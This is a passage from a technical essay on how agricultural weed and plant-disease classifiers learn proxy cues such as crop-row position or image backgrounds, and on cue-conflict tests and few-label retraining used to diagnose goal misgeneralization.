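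Row position is most useful when the plants' appearance changes but the sowing pattern does not, as in Stuttgart. It should help less when seedlings have died and left gaps, or when a weed stands where the next crop plant should be. It doesn't help at all if the farmer scattered the seed instead of sowing it in rows. The tests by Lottes and colleagues covered only sugar beet and do not show how well the network would work in a badly disrupted row.

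### Rules that treat every plant outside the row as a weed

Some systems use position as a fixed rule for identifying weeds. The sprayer in *Smart Soybean Production in Brazil* (Kool, de Jonge and Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) had to rely on position because its sensor could detect the glow of chlorophyll but could not tell one plant from another. Brazilian farmers often drive sprayers across the rows at an angle, so the rows pass under the sensor at regular intervals. The software used these intervals to predict where the next rows would be, up to two metres ahead, and counted any plant between the predicted rows as a weed.

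This rule can go wrong in two ways. First, a weed standing in the row survives because the rule does not count it as a weed. This is a specification error, because the machine did what its designers specified. Second, the software can fail to find the rows. In 2024 the soybeans came up so unevenly that the rows were hard to distinguish, and the method does not work once the leaves close over the gaps or when the sprayer drives parallel to the rows. These are capability failures, because the machine cannot carry out the rule.

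The rule can also enter a classifier through its labels. *A Rapidly Deployable Classification System using Visual Data* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method by Wendel and Underwood that labels plants automatically. Software finds the crop rows, labels any plant that does not touch a row as a weed, and labels the plant pixels along the centre of each row as crop. A classifier then learns from these labels to tell crops from weeds by the light they reflect. Some labels will be wrong, because weeds also grow in rows and stray crop seeds sprout between them. If the classifier reproduces those mistakes, the fault is in the labels, so it is again a specification error.

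The classifier won't necessarily reproduce these labelling errors, though. It works from reflected light, and most weeds of a given species grow outside the rows, where their labels are correct. It could therefore correctly identify weeds of the same species inside a row, even though their training labels are wrong.

A third classifier might spare in-row weeds even though people had labelled every plant in its training data correctly. If its training field had hardly any weeds in the rows, it could have learned to treat every plant in a row as crop. That would be a candidate for goal misgeneralization.

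### Eight pixels of background

Plant disease researchers have studied misleading backgrounds for longer, partly because so many of them use the same image collection, PlantVillage. It contains 54,305 photographs of single leaves on plain grey or black backgrounds, in 38 classes such as "potato, late blight". Classifiers often score above 98% on it.

In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) kept only eight pixels from each photograph: the four corners and the middle of each side. These pixels contain no leaf and no sign of disease. A simple model trained on them named the right class 49.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among 38 classes. When Noyan repeated the test on handwritten digits with uniform backgrounds, the model scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

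The likely explanation is that the photographers' lighting, camera settings or background sheets varied from one class to another. Removing the background might not help, since the same light falls on the leaf. Noyan tested this by reducing each photograph to a single measure of blur. A model using only that measure scored 11.7% with whole photographs and 10.0% with the leaves alone. This is weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result, because a model that always guessed the largest class, which makes up about a tenth of PlantVillage, would do about as well.

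The eight-pixel test shows that the collection contains a proxy cue, but not that any particular disease classifier uses it. Other results suggest that networks may use it much less than they could. Noyan recounts that an earlier network lost less than 1% of its performance on PlantVillage when its developers removed the backgrounds. In Dalal and colleagues' patch test, networks scored only 12.9% on patches from a 15-class version of PlantVillage, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Those networks had trained on whole images rather than enlarged patches, which may have lowered the score.

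Adding more photographs can make the problem worse. In one expanded version of PlantVillage that Noyan describes, 31% of the classes consisted entirely of field photographs and 48% entirely of laboratory ones. A classifier could narrow down the class by recognising whether a photograph was taken in a field or a laboratory. A weeding company would create a similar cue if it collected all its photographs of a new weed on a single farm.

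### Sugar beet leaves on agar

The strongest evidence that a plant classifier used the wrong cue comes from a laboratory study of Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues photographed discs of healthy and infected leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly. They used a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than the eye can distinguish. The network separated healthy from infected discs with 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously high because about half the infected discs had no visible spots.

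In Grad-CAM maps, the bright areas covered the leaf for healthy discs but the agar for infected discs, even when the infected leaf had obvious spots. The researchers then measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between the two groups. The network therefore had a usable cue in the area the maps highlighted, which makes this a stronger case than the shadows in sugarcane.

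A plant scientist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, and the researchers marked the leaf area in the training images accordingly. They then trained the network with a different loss:

loss = wrong answers + λ₁ · (sensitivity to the background)² + λ₂ · (size of the weights)²

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second grows when the network's output depends on features in the background, and the third keeps the network's weights small. The values λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, and the heat maps moved to the leaves, often to the disease spots.

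The improved maps are weak evidence that the correction worked, because the new penalty acts on the same gradients that Grad-CAM uses. The researchers also ran a more independent test, in which they replaced the background of every test image with a uniform filling:

| Filling | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the background areas | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

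An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing between healthy and infected. The leaves had not changed, so the original network's decisions must have depended on the background. Its 81% accuracy with the other filling suggests that it could also get some information from the leaf. However, accuracy differed so much between the two fillings that part of the drop may come from the background being unfamiliar to the network.

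A second network, trained on ordinary colour photographs, still used the background after the same correction. Schramowski and colleagues suggest that it had fewer other cues to use, because much of the useful information about the leaf lay outside the visible range.

They also describe a method that does not need access to a network's gradients. Someone identifies the misleading part of an image, and software makes copies in which that part varies at random while the label stays the same. In a test on small pictures of clothing with planted decoy pixels, adding one copy per training image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%. For a weed classifier, the copies might show the same plant with different shadows. Both methods require someone to find the misleading cue first.

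### Leaves alone and backgrounds alone

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, tested one network on three versions of the same PlantVillage photographs, which covered 15 classes of tomato, potato and pepper leaves. They had trained the network on a mixture of whole images, leaves on a black background, and leaves on random backgrounds to discourage it from using the original backgrounds.

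| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 98.97% |
| Leaf only | 96.62% |
| Background only | 23.58% |

They summarise the comparison in a *background bias coefficient*:

(accuracy on whole images − accuracy on backgrounds) / accuracy on whole images = (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762

Despite the coefficient's name, a higher value means *less* dependence on the background. The leaf and the background can carry the same information, so the network's predictive ability cannot be divided between them. Molhi and colleagues conclude that about 76% of it comes from the leaf, but the network kept almost all its accuracy with the leaf alone.

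The coefficient also depends on how easy it is to guess the right class. A network that learned nothing from the background would still be right 6.7% of the time by guessing among 15 classes, which would give a coefficient of 0.93. If a crop-or-weed classifier scored 98% on whole images and 50% on backgrounds by guessing between its two classes, its coefficient would be 0.49, even though it did not use the background. Comparing coefficients from disease and weed classifiers therefore requires adjusting them for chance first.

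The 23.58% may also overstate the role of the background. Removing a leaf leaves a leaf-shaped hole, whose outline can help identify the plant. The software found leaves by their colour, so it may also have left some brown, diseased tissue in the background. Molhi and colleagues published the three-way comparison only for the network trained on altered backgrounds, not for the earlier version, so readers cannot tell how much that training helped.

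### How the cases fit the definition

A classifier shows goal misgeneralization only if it was trained on correct labels but does badly in a new setting, a few new labels would repair it, and its decisions already accomplish some other task almost perfectly. None of these studies tested all three conditions.

| Classifier | Did well in training conditions but badly in new ones? | Would a few labels repair it? | Do its decisions accomplish another task? |
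|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea grass in sugarcane | No new field tested | Untested | Untested, though heat maps suggest shadows |
| OpenSprayer networks | No new field tested | Untested | Untested |
| Sugar beet, image sequences | No, it transferred well | No repair needed | Untested |
| Sugar beet, single images, later growth stage | Probably | Untested | Untested, though size is a candidate |
| Earlier PlantVillage network | Yes, 99% fell to 31% on other online images | Untested | Untested |
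| Leaf spot on agar | Yes, with altered backgrounds | Untested | Partly tested |
| PlantVillage leaves and backgrounds | No new setting tested | Untested | Unlikely, given 96.62% on leaves alone |

The table omits systems that treat every plant outside the row as a weed, because the definition excludes errors caused by a faulty rule or faulty labels.

The leaf-spot network comes closest. Its decisions depended on the agar, but the researchers did not measure how well the rule "detect agar from infected samples" predicted them. They could have tested this by pairing healthy leaves with agar from infected samples, and infected leaves with agar from healthy ones. If the network's decisions had matched the agar nearly every time, it would have met the third condition.

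Testing the second condition would require a separate experiment. The correction shows that a network of this design can learn to diagnose the disease from the leaf. But because it used leaf outlines across the training images and a new loss, it does not show whether the original network already extracted the signs of disease and needed only a few examples to start using them.

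## How can setting cues against each other reveal the learned target?

The leaf-spot study did not pair healthy leaves with agar from infected samples, which would have been a *cue-conflict test*. In such a test, the tester runs the classifier on cases where the cues conflict and records which cue its answers follow. The test uses only the classifier's decisions, so it also works on a commercial machine whose network outsiders cannot examine.

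### The steps

1. List the candidate proxy cues, such as plant size or row position.
2. Find or make conflict cases for one candidate, in both directions. For row position, these are crop plants outside the row and weeds inside it.
3. Before running the machine, write down the errors that each explanation predicts, for ordinary plants as well as conflict cases.
4. Run the classifier on every group and compare its errors with the predictions.

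How the training images were labelled can suggest candidates for the learned target. *Unsupervised semantic label generation in agricultural fields* (Roggiolani, Rückin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that labels field images automatically. It labels plants on a detected crop row as crop and plants well clear of every row as weeds. It leaves the plants in between unlabelled, because their labels would often be wrong. This removes many errors, but a network trained only on these labels would never see a plant labelled as a weed on a row or one labelled as crop away from a row, so row position is a candidate for what it learned.

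"Row position" can also refer to two different cues that a network might use, whether a plant stands on the row line and whether it stands at the usual distance from its neighbours. The image-sequence network of Lottes and colleagues could learn the spacing cue. Moving a crop plant sideways out of the row disturbs both cues, while moving it half a space along the row disturbs only the spacing.

For row position, the third step might produce these predictions:

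| Explanation | Crop in row | Crop off row | Weed off row | Weed in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot treats whatever stands off the row | Few errors | Nearly all wrong | Few errors | Nearly all wrong |
| The robot often cannot tell the plants apart, wherever they stand | Some errors | Some errors | Some errors | Some errors |
| Crop leaves hide the in-row weeds | Few errors | Few errors | Few errors | Many errors |
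| The robot calls too many plants "weed" | Many errors | Many errors | Few errors | Few errors |

In-row weeds are much easier to find than stray crop plants, but a tester who used only in-row weeds could not tell the first explanation from the third.

### An invented example with two robots

Suppose a company tests two robots on a new farm, with 100 plants in each group. All the numbers in this example are invented.

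| Group | Robot A's errors | Robot B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crop in row | 4 | 30 |
| Crop off row | 88 | 33 |
| Weed off row | 5 | 29 |
| Weed in row | 90 | 32 |
| All 400 plants | 187 | 124 |

Robot A is right about 95.5% of the ordinary plants but 11% of the conflict cases. Robot B is right about roughly seven plants in ten, wherever they stand.

Two simple models make the comparison exact. The position model predicts an error rate of 95% in the conflict cases and 5% elsewhere. The constant-rate model predicts the same error rate for every plant, using whatever rate fits the robot best, which is 46.75% for A and 31% for B. A model's *log-likelihood* measures how probable it made the observed results:

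log-likelihood = Σ [errors × ln(e) + correct decisions × ln(1 − e)]

Here e is the error rate that the model predicts for a group, and the sum runs over the groups. The result is negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. For Robot A under the position model, the calculation is:

ordinary plants: 9 × ln(0.05) + 191 × ln(0.95) ≈ −37

conflict cases: 178 × ln(0.95) + 22 × ln(0.05) ≈ −75

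The total is about −112. The other three totals come from the same formula:

| Model | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −112 | −592 |
| One constant error rate | −276 | −248 |

The position model fits Robot A's results far better than the constant-rate model does, and the reverse is true for Robot B. The differences are 164 and 344, when a difference of 5 would mean that one model made the results about 150 times as probable as the other did. The constant-rate model had an advantage, because its rate was calculated from the results, while the position model's rates were fixed in advance. Like the comparison between agents and devices, this one is between a model that includes a target and a model that includes only an error rate.

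The calculation treats each plant as a separate piece of evidence. If 50 of the plants stood in the same patch of shade, the robot might get them all wrong for the same reason, and the evidence would be weaker than calculated. Spreading the test plants over many rows and several times of day reduces this problem.

Robot A's decisions match the rule "treat everything off the row" for 369 of the 400 plants, or 92%. This is good evidence that Robot A learned that rule as its target. It does not establish goal misgeneralization, which also requires that the training labels were correct and that a few new labels would repair the classifier. Robot B's results are strong evidence that it did not learn the same rule, but they don't show why Robot B fails.

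### Why the overall error rate misleads

In the balanced test Robot A looks worse than Robot B, with 47% errors against 31%. On a working farm, A's overall error rate depends on how common the conflict cases are. Suppose they make up 2% of the plants on the farm that supplied its training images and 30% on the new farm. Robot A gets 4.5% of ordinary plants and 89% of conflict cases wrong, so its overall error rates are:

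home farm: 0.98 × 4.5% + 0.02 × 89% ≈ 6%

new farm: 0.70 × 4.5% + 0.30 × 89% ≈ 30%

Robot B, which got 31% of the test plants wrong, would also get about 30% wrong on the new farm. If its camera had worked well enough at home to keep its errors to 6%, its error rate would match Robot A's on each farm. A farmer who counted only total errors could not tell the robots apart, although Robot A needs training images of in-row weeds and stray crop plants, and Robot B might need a better camera or a lamp.

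Robot A behaves the same way on both farms, with the same two error rates, and only the mixture of plants is different. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this kind of shift, with α at 0.02 and β at 0.30.

### Conflict cases that grow in the field

Some conflict cases occur naturally, because weeds grow in crop rows and spilled seed grows into crop plants between the rows. *RoWeeder* (De Marinis, Vessio and Castellano, 2024) scored a network on all four groups in drone images of sugar beet from Rheinbach, Germany. A program had labelled the training images by a simple rule that counted any plant touching a detected row as crop and every other plant as a weed. The researchers used human labels only for testing. The table gives the F1 scores of the rule and of the best network trained on its labels.

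| | Crop in row | Crop off row | Weed off row | Weed in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row rule | 69.4% | 1.9% | 55.6% | 0.1% |
| Network trained on the rule's labels | 71.9% | 42.4% | 59.8% | 40.3% |

By construction, the rule fails almost completely in both conflict groups. The network does much better there, so it has learned something about how the plants look and is not just reproducing the rule.

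The network's scores are still lower in the conflict groups, but this doesn't show that it relied on position, because F1, like precision, depends on how common each class is within a group. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of weeds and 80% of crop plants in every group. Its F1 for weeds is 0.88 in a group of 90 weeds and 10 crop plants, but 0.44 in a group of 10 weeds and 90 crop plants. Calculating the percentage of errors in each group, as in the two-robot example, avoids this problem.

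If this network relied on position, that would also be a specification error, because its labels followed the rows. De Marinis and colleagues trained a version on human labels, which raised the overall F1 from 75.3% to 82.8%. That version would allow a fairer test of goal misgeneralization, but they compared in-row and off-row plants only for the methods based on row detection.

Natural conflict cases can differ from ordinary plants in other ways. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) notes that unusual pairings of object and background in existing photographs are not random. Stray crop plants, for instance, may cluster where the seed drill turned, and the soil there may be more compacted. A tester can allow for this by matching each conflict plant with an ordinary plant of the same species and size from the same part of the field. The tester also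 needs a rule for whether to label a stray soybean as a crop plant or a weed.

### Moving real plants

Growing plants in containers lets the tester decide which ones stand in the row. In *Targeted weed management of Palmer amaranth using robotics and deep learning (YOLOv7)*, Balabantaray, Behera and colleagues (2024) built a movable test strip from five tubs, each with two rows of maize and randomly scattered Palmer amaranth. They tested how well a robot sprayed the weeds, not which cues it used, and did not count in-row weeds separately, but their trial shows what can go wrong when using containers.

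The tubs stood on concrete, and the researchers had to trim the maize so the robot could pass over it. Daylight was much brighter than the light in the greenhouse where they had taken the training photographs, so they lowered the score threshold to 0.25. In each of three passes over the same tubs, the robot sprayed 21 to 24 of the 37 weeds and 13 or 14 empty spots, but no maize. These were repeated tests of the same 37 weeds, not 111 independent tests, and only some of the weeds would have stood in a row.

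A tester who uses potted plants for a cue-conflict test should also put some of them in their usual places. If the robot misses potted weeds between the rows as often as potted weeds in the rows, the cause is more likely to be the pots, the light or the greenhouse growing conditions than the plants' position.

A physical change can also be too weak to reveal whether a robot relies on a cue. The Steketee IC, a mechanical hoe, locates lettuce plants partly by using a Fourier transform to detect their regular spacing. In *Field Performance Evaluation Method for a Machine Vision Based Intra Row Hoeing*, Hemming, de Jong and colleagues removed about a quarter of the lettuces at random from half of their 48 plots. They expected the broken pattern to cause more errors, but found no difference in performance. Dense weeds did increase the damage to the crop.

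The machine is designed to use spacing, but the test failed to detect this, probably because the remaining lettuces kept enough of the pattern for the calculation to work. If the machine had been a learned classifier, a tester might have wrongly ruled out spacing as a cue. Moving lettuces to the wrong positions would have been a stronger test than removing them. Hemming and colleagues recorded both the signals sent to the knives and the knives' actual movements, a precaution worth copying because it makes it possible to tell a wrong decision from a slow blade.

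### Editing photographs

Editing images gives the tester the most control. The tester can cut a weed out of a photograph and paste it into the crop row, leaving everything else the same. However, the result may look unnatural because of a hard edge, a missing shadow or light from the wrong side, and that alone may cause the classifier to make a mistake.

Studies of everyday objects have developed ways to check whether the editing itself causes errors. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) pastes objects onto many kinds of background, always at one fixed size, and also pastes each object back onto its own surroundings. In that last case the image is edited but the object and background don't conflict, so a loss of accuracy measures the effect of the editing. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares two edited images of the same object at the same place and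 size, one with a background from the object's own class and the other with a random background. For a weeding robot, the tester could paste the same weed into the row in one copy of a photograph and between the rows in another. If the robot gets only the in-row copy wrong, the pasting is unlikely to be the cause.

Cutting out a plant also leaves a hole. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) replaces its plain grey filling with real scenes to check whether the grey caused its results, and a weed tester could similarly fill the hole with soil from the same photograph. Using image-generating software is riskier. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* warns that such software can add unwanted objects to a background. In a field photograph, that might mean an extra, unlabelled seedling.

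### Shape against texture

The best-known cue-conflict test in computer vision comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Its images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the surface of an elephant. People mostly named the shape. ResNet-50 typically names the texture in 70 to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture, but later work has shown how much the result depends on how the test is built.

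*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested the same ResNet-50 on original and altered conflict images. When the network's answer matched one of the two cues, it chose the shape 21.4% of the time with the original images, 66.3% when the texture no longer covered the background, and 87.7% when the object was also shrunk to half its size. A weeding robot might likewise seem to depend heavily on position if the test photographs showed crisp rows and dusty leaves, and hardly at all if the rows were ragged and the leaves clean. The test images should therefore resemble the field where the robot will work.

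Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the usual score, which is a ratio:

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores 0.8, the same as a network that names them in 80% and 20%. The first network can hardly recognise anything, so the ratio can make a capability failure look like a competent preference for shape. Reporting the errors in all four groups prevents this, because a robot that cannot recognise plants will also do badly on the ordinary ones.

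The original test also counted only a small set of possible answers. When Kim and colleagues allowed every label the networks had learned, convolutional networks on average named the shape in 4% of the images, the texture in 21%, and neither in most. A weed detector can also give neither answer, by failing to mark a plant. As with the camera view on See & Spray, the tester should count unmarked in-row weeds separately from those marked as crop.

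Some of the images were hard for people too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 volunteers to name shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on the textures in the original images was only 0.29, compared with 0.80 for a new set the researchers designed to be clearer. Before using edited field photographs, a tester could similarly ask weed specialists to identify the plants, then discard any photographs the specialists disagree on.

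Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a network may follow a cue in a conflict because it is more conspicuous, even though the network could manage without it. They therefore weakened one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. So the network depended much more on these local shapes than on texture.

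A tester could run a similar experiment on Robot A by covering the neighbouring plants in each photograph, so that no row was visible, and counting the errors again. If Robot A now sorted most plants correctly, that would support the wrong-target explanation, because the robot could still recognise plants by their appearance but had been following the row instead. If it did badly, it might have had no other usable cue, or the covers might have confused it. Pasting ordinary plants next to similar covers would help to check whether the covers were confusing it.

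### When in-row weeds are harder to see

In many fields, occlusion by the crop is a serious alternative to the position explanation. Gómez, Moreno and Andújar (2025), in *Intelligent Inter- and Intra-Row Early Weed Detection in Commercial Maize Crops*, report that many of the in-row weeds in their Spanish maize fields overlapped with the crop, particularly at later growth stages. A robot could miss such weeds because maize leaves covered them, even if it did not use row position.

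Crop plants off the row are the main control because they usually stand in the open. Robot A got 88% of them wrong, which hidden leaves cannot explain. A second control compares in-row and off-row weeds with the same visible leaf area. The tester could also lay a cut maize leaf over some off-row weeds. If the robot then missed them as often as it missed in-row weeds, covering would be enough to explain the in-row misses.

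Spray aimed at neighbouring weeds can hit an in-row weed by accident, which can bias the test in the other direction. This may have happened in the dye test of See & Spray. Langosco and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in CoinRun by calculating how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it anyway. For a sprayer, the corresponding baseline is how often spray aimed at other plants would land on an in-row weed.

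### When the right cue is not on the list

Robot B's errors are unrelated to row position, but they could still follow a proxy cue that nobody tested. If the company had recorded each plant's height and found that 110 of Robot B's 124 errors involved tall weeds or short crop plants, Robot B would show a pattern almost as clear as Robot A's. The first table would not have shown this pattern because each of its four groups contained plants of many sizes.

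The tester should record several properties of every plant, such as its height, its distance from the row, the shade on it and the type of soil around it. The tester can then regroup the same errors to check other explanations. But anyone who tries enough groupings will find some pattern by chance, so the tester should write down what a cue found this way predicts and then test it on new plants.

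### When cues combine

A classifier may use several cues at once. *Noise or Signal* (2020) compared a network's answer for a full photograph with its answers for the object on a random background and for the background alone. One of its categories covers photographs that the network gets right only when the object and its usual background appear together. For these photographs, testing each cue separately would suggest that neither helps the network.

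Comparing the two models in the invented example can also mislead when a cue has only partial influence. Suppose Robot C makes 5 errors in each ordinary group and 45 in each conflict group. Row position clearly affects Robot C's performance, because it makes nine times as many errors in the conflict groups. Yet the constant-rate model, in which position has no effect, fits better than the position model, with a log-likelihood of about −225 compared with about −374. The position model fits poorly because it predicts errors in 95% of conflict cases, not 45%. A third model, with one error rate for ordinary plants and another for conflict cases, scores about −177 and fits much better than either.

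The tester can then measure how strongly position influences the decision by placing crop plants at increasing distances from the row, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 centimetres. If Robot C weighs position against leaf shape, its errors should rise gradually with distance, and it should misclassify plants with less distinctive leaves at shorter distances. If it applies a fixed boundary to only some plants, its errors should jump at one distance, and the tester can look for what those plants have in common.

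## What does it show when a few new labels repair the classifier?

Robot A, in the invented example, sorted plants by their position in the row. Its errors do not show whether it could have recognised them by their leaves instead. Tuning it on a few new labels can test this. A handful of labelled images from the target field seems too few to teach a network what pigweed leaves look like, but it might be enough to make the network rely on leaves it can already recognise. If a few labels repair the classifier, that is some evidence that the network could already tell the plants apart by their leaves.

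### Tuning the whole model or only its last layer

Most of an image classifier's layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, its features z₁, z₂ and so on. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Tuning the whole model can change both the features and the weights. *Last-layer retraining* keeps the features fixed and fits only new weights and a new constant b. If this repairs the classifier, the features must already have contained the distinction.

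Last-layer retraining is also the harder test to pass, because the features may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. A failed last-layer repair therefore does not prove that a classifier lacks the capability. In *AgriField-40K*, Tzouras, Pegios and Nalpantidis (2026) compared the two versions on DeepWeeds, a collection of Australian weed photographs, using thousands of labelled images. Starting from a network trained on everyday photographs, retraining the last layer gave 86.0% accuracy and tuning the whole network gave 92.2%. When they first added small modules and trained them on about 32,000 unlabelled field images, last-layer accuracy rose to 88.6%.

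### Birds on the wrong background

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson popularized repairing a misled classifier by retraining its last layer. One of their tests used Waterbirds, images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds appeared on their usual background. The classifier scored 98.1% on average but 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. After they retrained the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of each combination, the worst score rose to 92.9% and the average fell to 94.2%.

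They also trained a network on images in which every bird had its usual background. It scored only 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but about 94% when the birds stood on plain grey. It could recognise the birds even though the background alone was enough to classify every training image. But some of that skill may have come from its earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

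In a test without pretraining, retraining the last layer did not always work when the training data had no conflict cases. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and another picture below, which determined the correct label. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, the networks relied on the digit completely and scored 0% on the worst conflict cases. Retraining the last layer could still recover the lower picture if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or a truck. When the digit agreed with the label only 99% of the time, recovery worked well for all three kinds of picture. By analogy, a classifier trained on a source field with no conflict cases might learn plant size so easily that it never develops usable features for leaf shape.

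Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer in this test because removing the misleading cue can give unreliable results. A blank top half looks more like a 1 than a 0, so the network may still be classifying by the digit. The same problem could affect a test that covers a plant's neighbours to hide the crop row. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* later used last-layer retraining to measure how much information about the intended cue a network's features contain.

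### What later work found

The choice of new labels matters a great deal. Earlier researchers found that last-layer retraining helped even when the new images seemed as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) traced the benefit mainly to a better balance between the groups. Retraining gave no improvement when the balance was the same as in training.

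The labelled images for a weeding robot must therefore include conflict cases. If these make up 2% of the plants and someone labels 25 plants at random, the chance of including no conflict cases is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. A tester who then found no improvement would have learned very little. The tester can avoid this by choosing equal numbers of plants from the four groups in the cue-conflict test.

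A repaired score also does not prove that the classifier has stopped using the proxy cue. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But heat maps showed that some of the neurons kept after retraining responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Accuracy also rose in both malignant groups and fell in both benign ones, so part of the gain may have come from calling more lesions malignant, much as a sprayer set to a higher sensitivity treats more weeds.

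The last layer can itself be biased toward a misleading cue. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual training methods favour features that vary a lot between images. Suppose a network's size feature varies five times as much as its leaf-shape feature. Leaf shape then needs a weight five times as large to influence the score equally. Its squared weight is 25 times as large, and training usually favours small squared weights, so the classifier tends to rely on size.

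*Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling the features so that they vary equally and are uncorrelated. It requires no labels and made classifiers more robust in several standard tests. It becomes unreliable when there are few images and many features, but unlabelled photographs of the target field could supply more. A tester whose last-layer repair has failed could try whitening before concluding that the features are inadequate.

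Which layers need tuning may also help identify the fault. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tuned one block of layers at a time. Tuning the first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for new subtypes of familiar classes, and the last layer for misleading cues. For a weeding robot, these shifts could correspond to dust on the lens, an unfamiliar weed species and a proxy cue.

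Nobody seems to have tried this diagnosis on weeds, and it has at least two weaknesses. First, tuning the last layer also worked best when Lee and colleagues systematically swapped the labels, which is closer to a specification error than to a misleading cue. Second, the differences between tuning one layer and another can be small. On medical images from a new hospital, where the main change was in lighting, tuning the earliest layer raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%, while tuning only the last layer raised it to 90.1%.

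### Twenty-five labelled images from a new field

The most direct evidence on weeds comes from Prabhakar and colleagues. They photographed cotton fields from a drone at 25 feet and used an existing collection of soybean images taken the same way in the same part of the United States. They also used two public collections: CoFly-WeedDB, which contains low-altitude drone images, and a set of ground-level photographs of weeds in cotton. They started with detectors already trained to find everyday objects, trained each on one collection, and then tuned it on 5, 10 or 25 labelled images from another. They repeated this with four or five random selections of images.

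The table gives the average mAP50 out of 100. The last column is for a detector trained on the target collection without any other farm images.

| Source → target | No target labels | 5 images | 10 images | 25 images | Full target training set | Target collection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton → soybean | 57.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 80.0 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| Ground-level weeds → soybean | 6.0 | 40.9 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
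| CoFly → soybean | 4.1 | 37.2 | 49.5 | 62.9 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Soybean → cotton | 7.5 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 35.1 | 37.4 |
| Ground-level weeds → cotton | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 43.2 | 37.4 |
| CoFly → cotton | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 41.3 | 37.4 |

After being tuned on 25 soybean images, the cotton detector slightly outscored a detector trained on the whole soybean training set. Its earlier training on cotton images evidently helped it in soybean fields, and the 84.9 it reached when tuned on the full soybean training set supports this. The process required more than 25 labelled soybean images, because Prabhakar and colleagues used others to choose which version of each tuned detector to keep.

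They also tried two ways of adapting a detector with unlabelled target images. *Adversarial alignment* trains the detector so that a second network cannot predict from the detector's features which collection an image came from. *Self-distillation* is a form of pseudo-labelling in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the detector.

The results were uneven. Self-distillation raised the soybean detector's score on ground-level weeds from 18.8 to 36.9 and the cotton detector's from 31.8 to 42.3, but lowered the CoFly detector's from 14.3 to 6.3. Five labels had helped the cotton detector on soybean images, but self-distillation lowered its score there from 57.8 to 50.3, and alignment lowered it to 42.8. No detector adapted to the cotton drone images in this way scored above 10. Training failed completely when Prabhakar and colleagues tried to align the CoFly detector with the soybean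 images. They used the default settings, so careful tuning might have given better results.

Neither method receives new information about which plants are weeds, so a repair without labels would be stronger evidence that the images looked unfamiliar than that the classifier had learned the wrong target.

### Did the new labels teach the task?

A fast repair may mean only that the task is easy to learn. Shah and colleagues define capability by comparison with learning the task from scratch, so the test needs a control network that has no source-field training and is tuned on the same labels. For the move from cotton to soybean, the obvious control is the original everyday-object detector tuned on the same 25 soybean images. Prabhakar and colleagues do not report this control in their main results.

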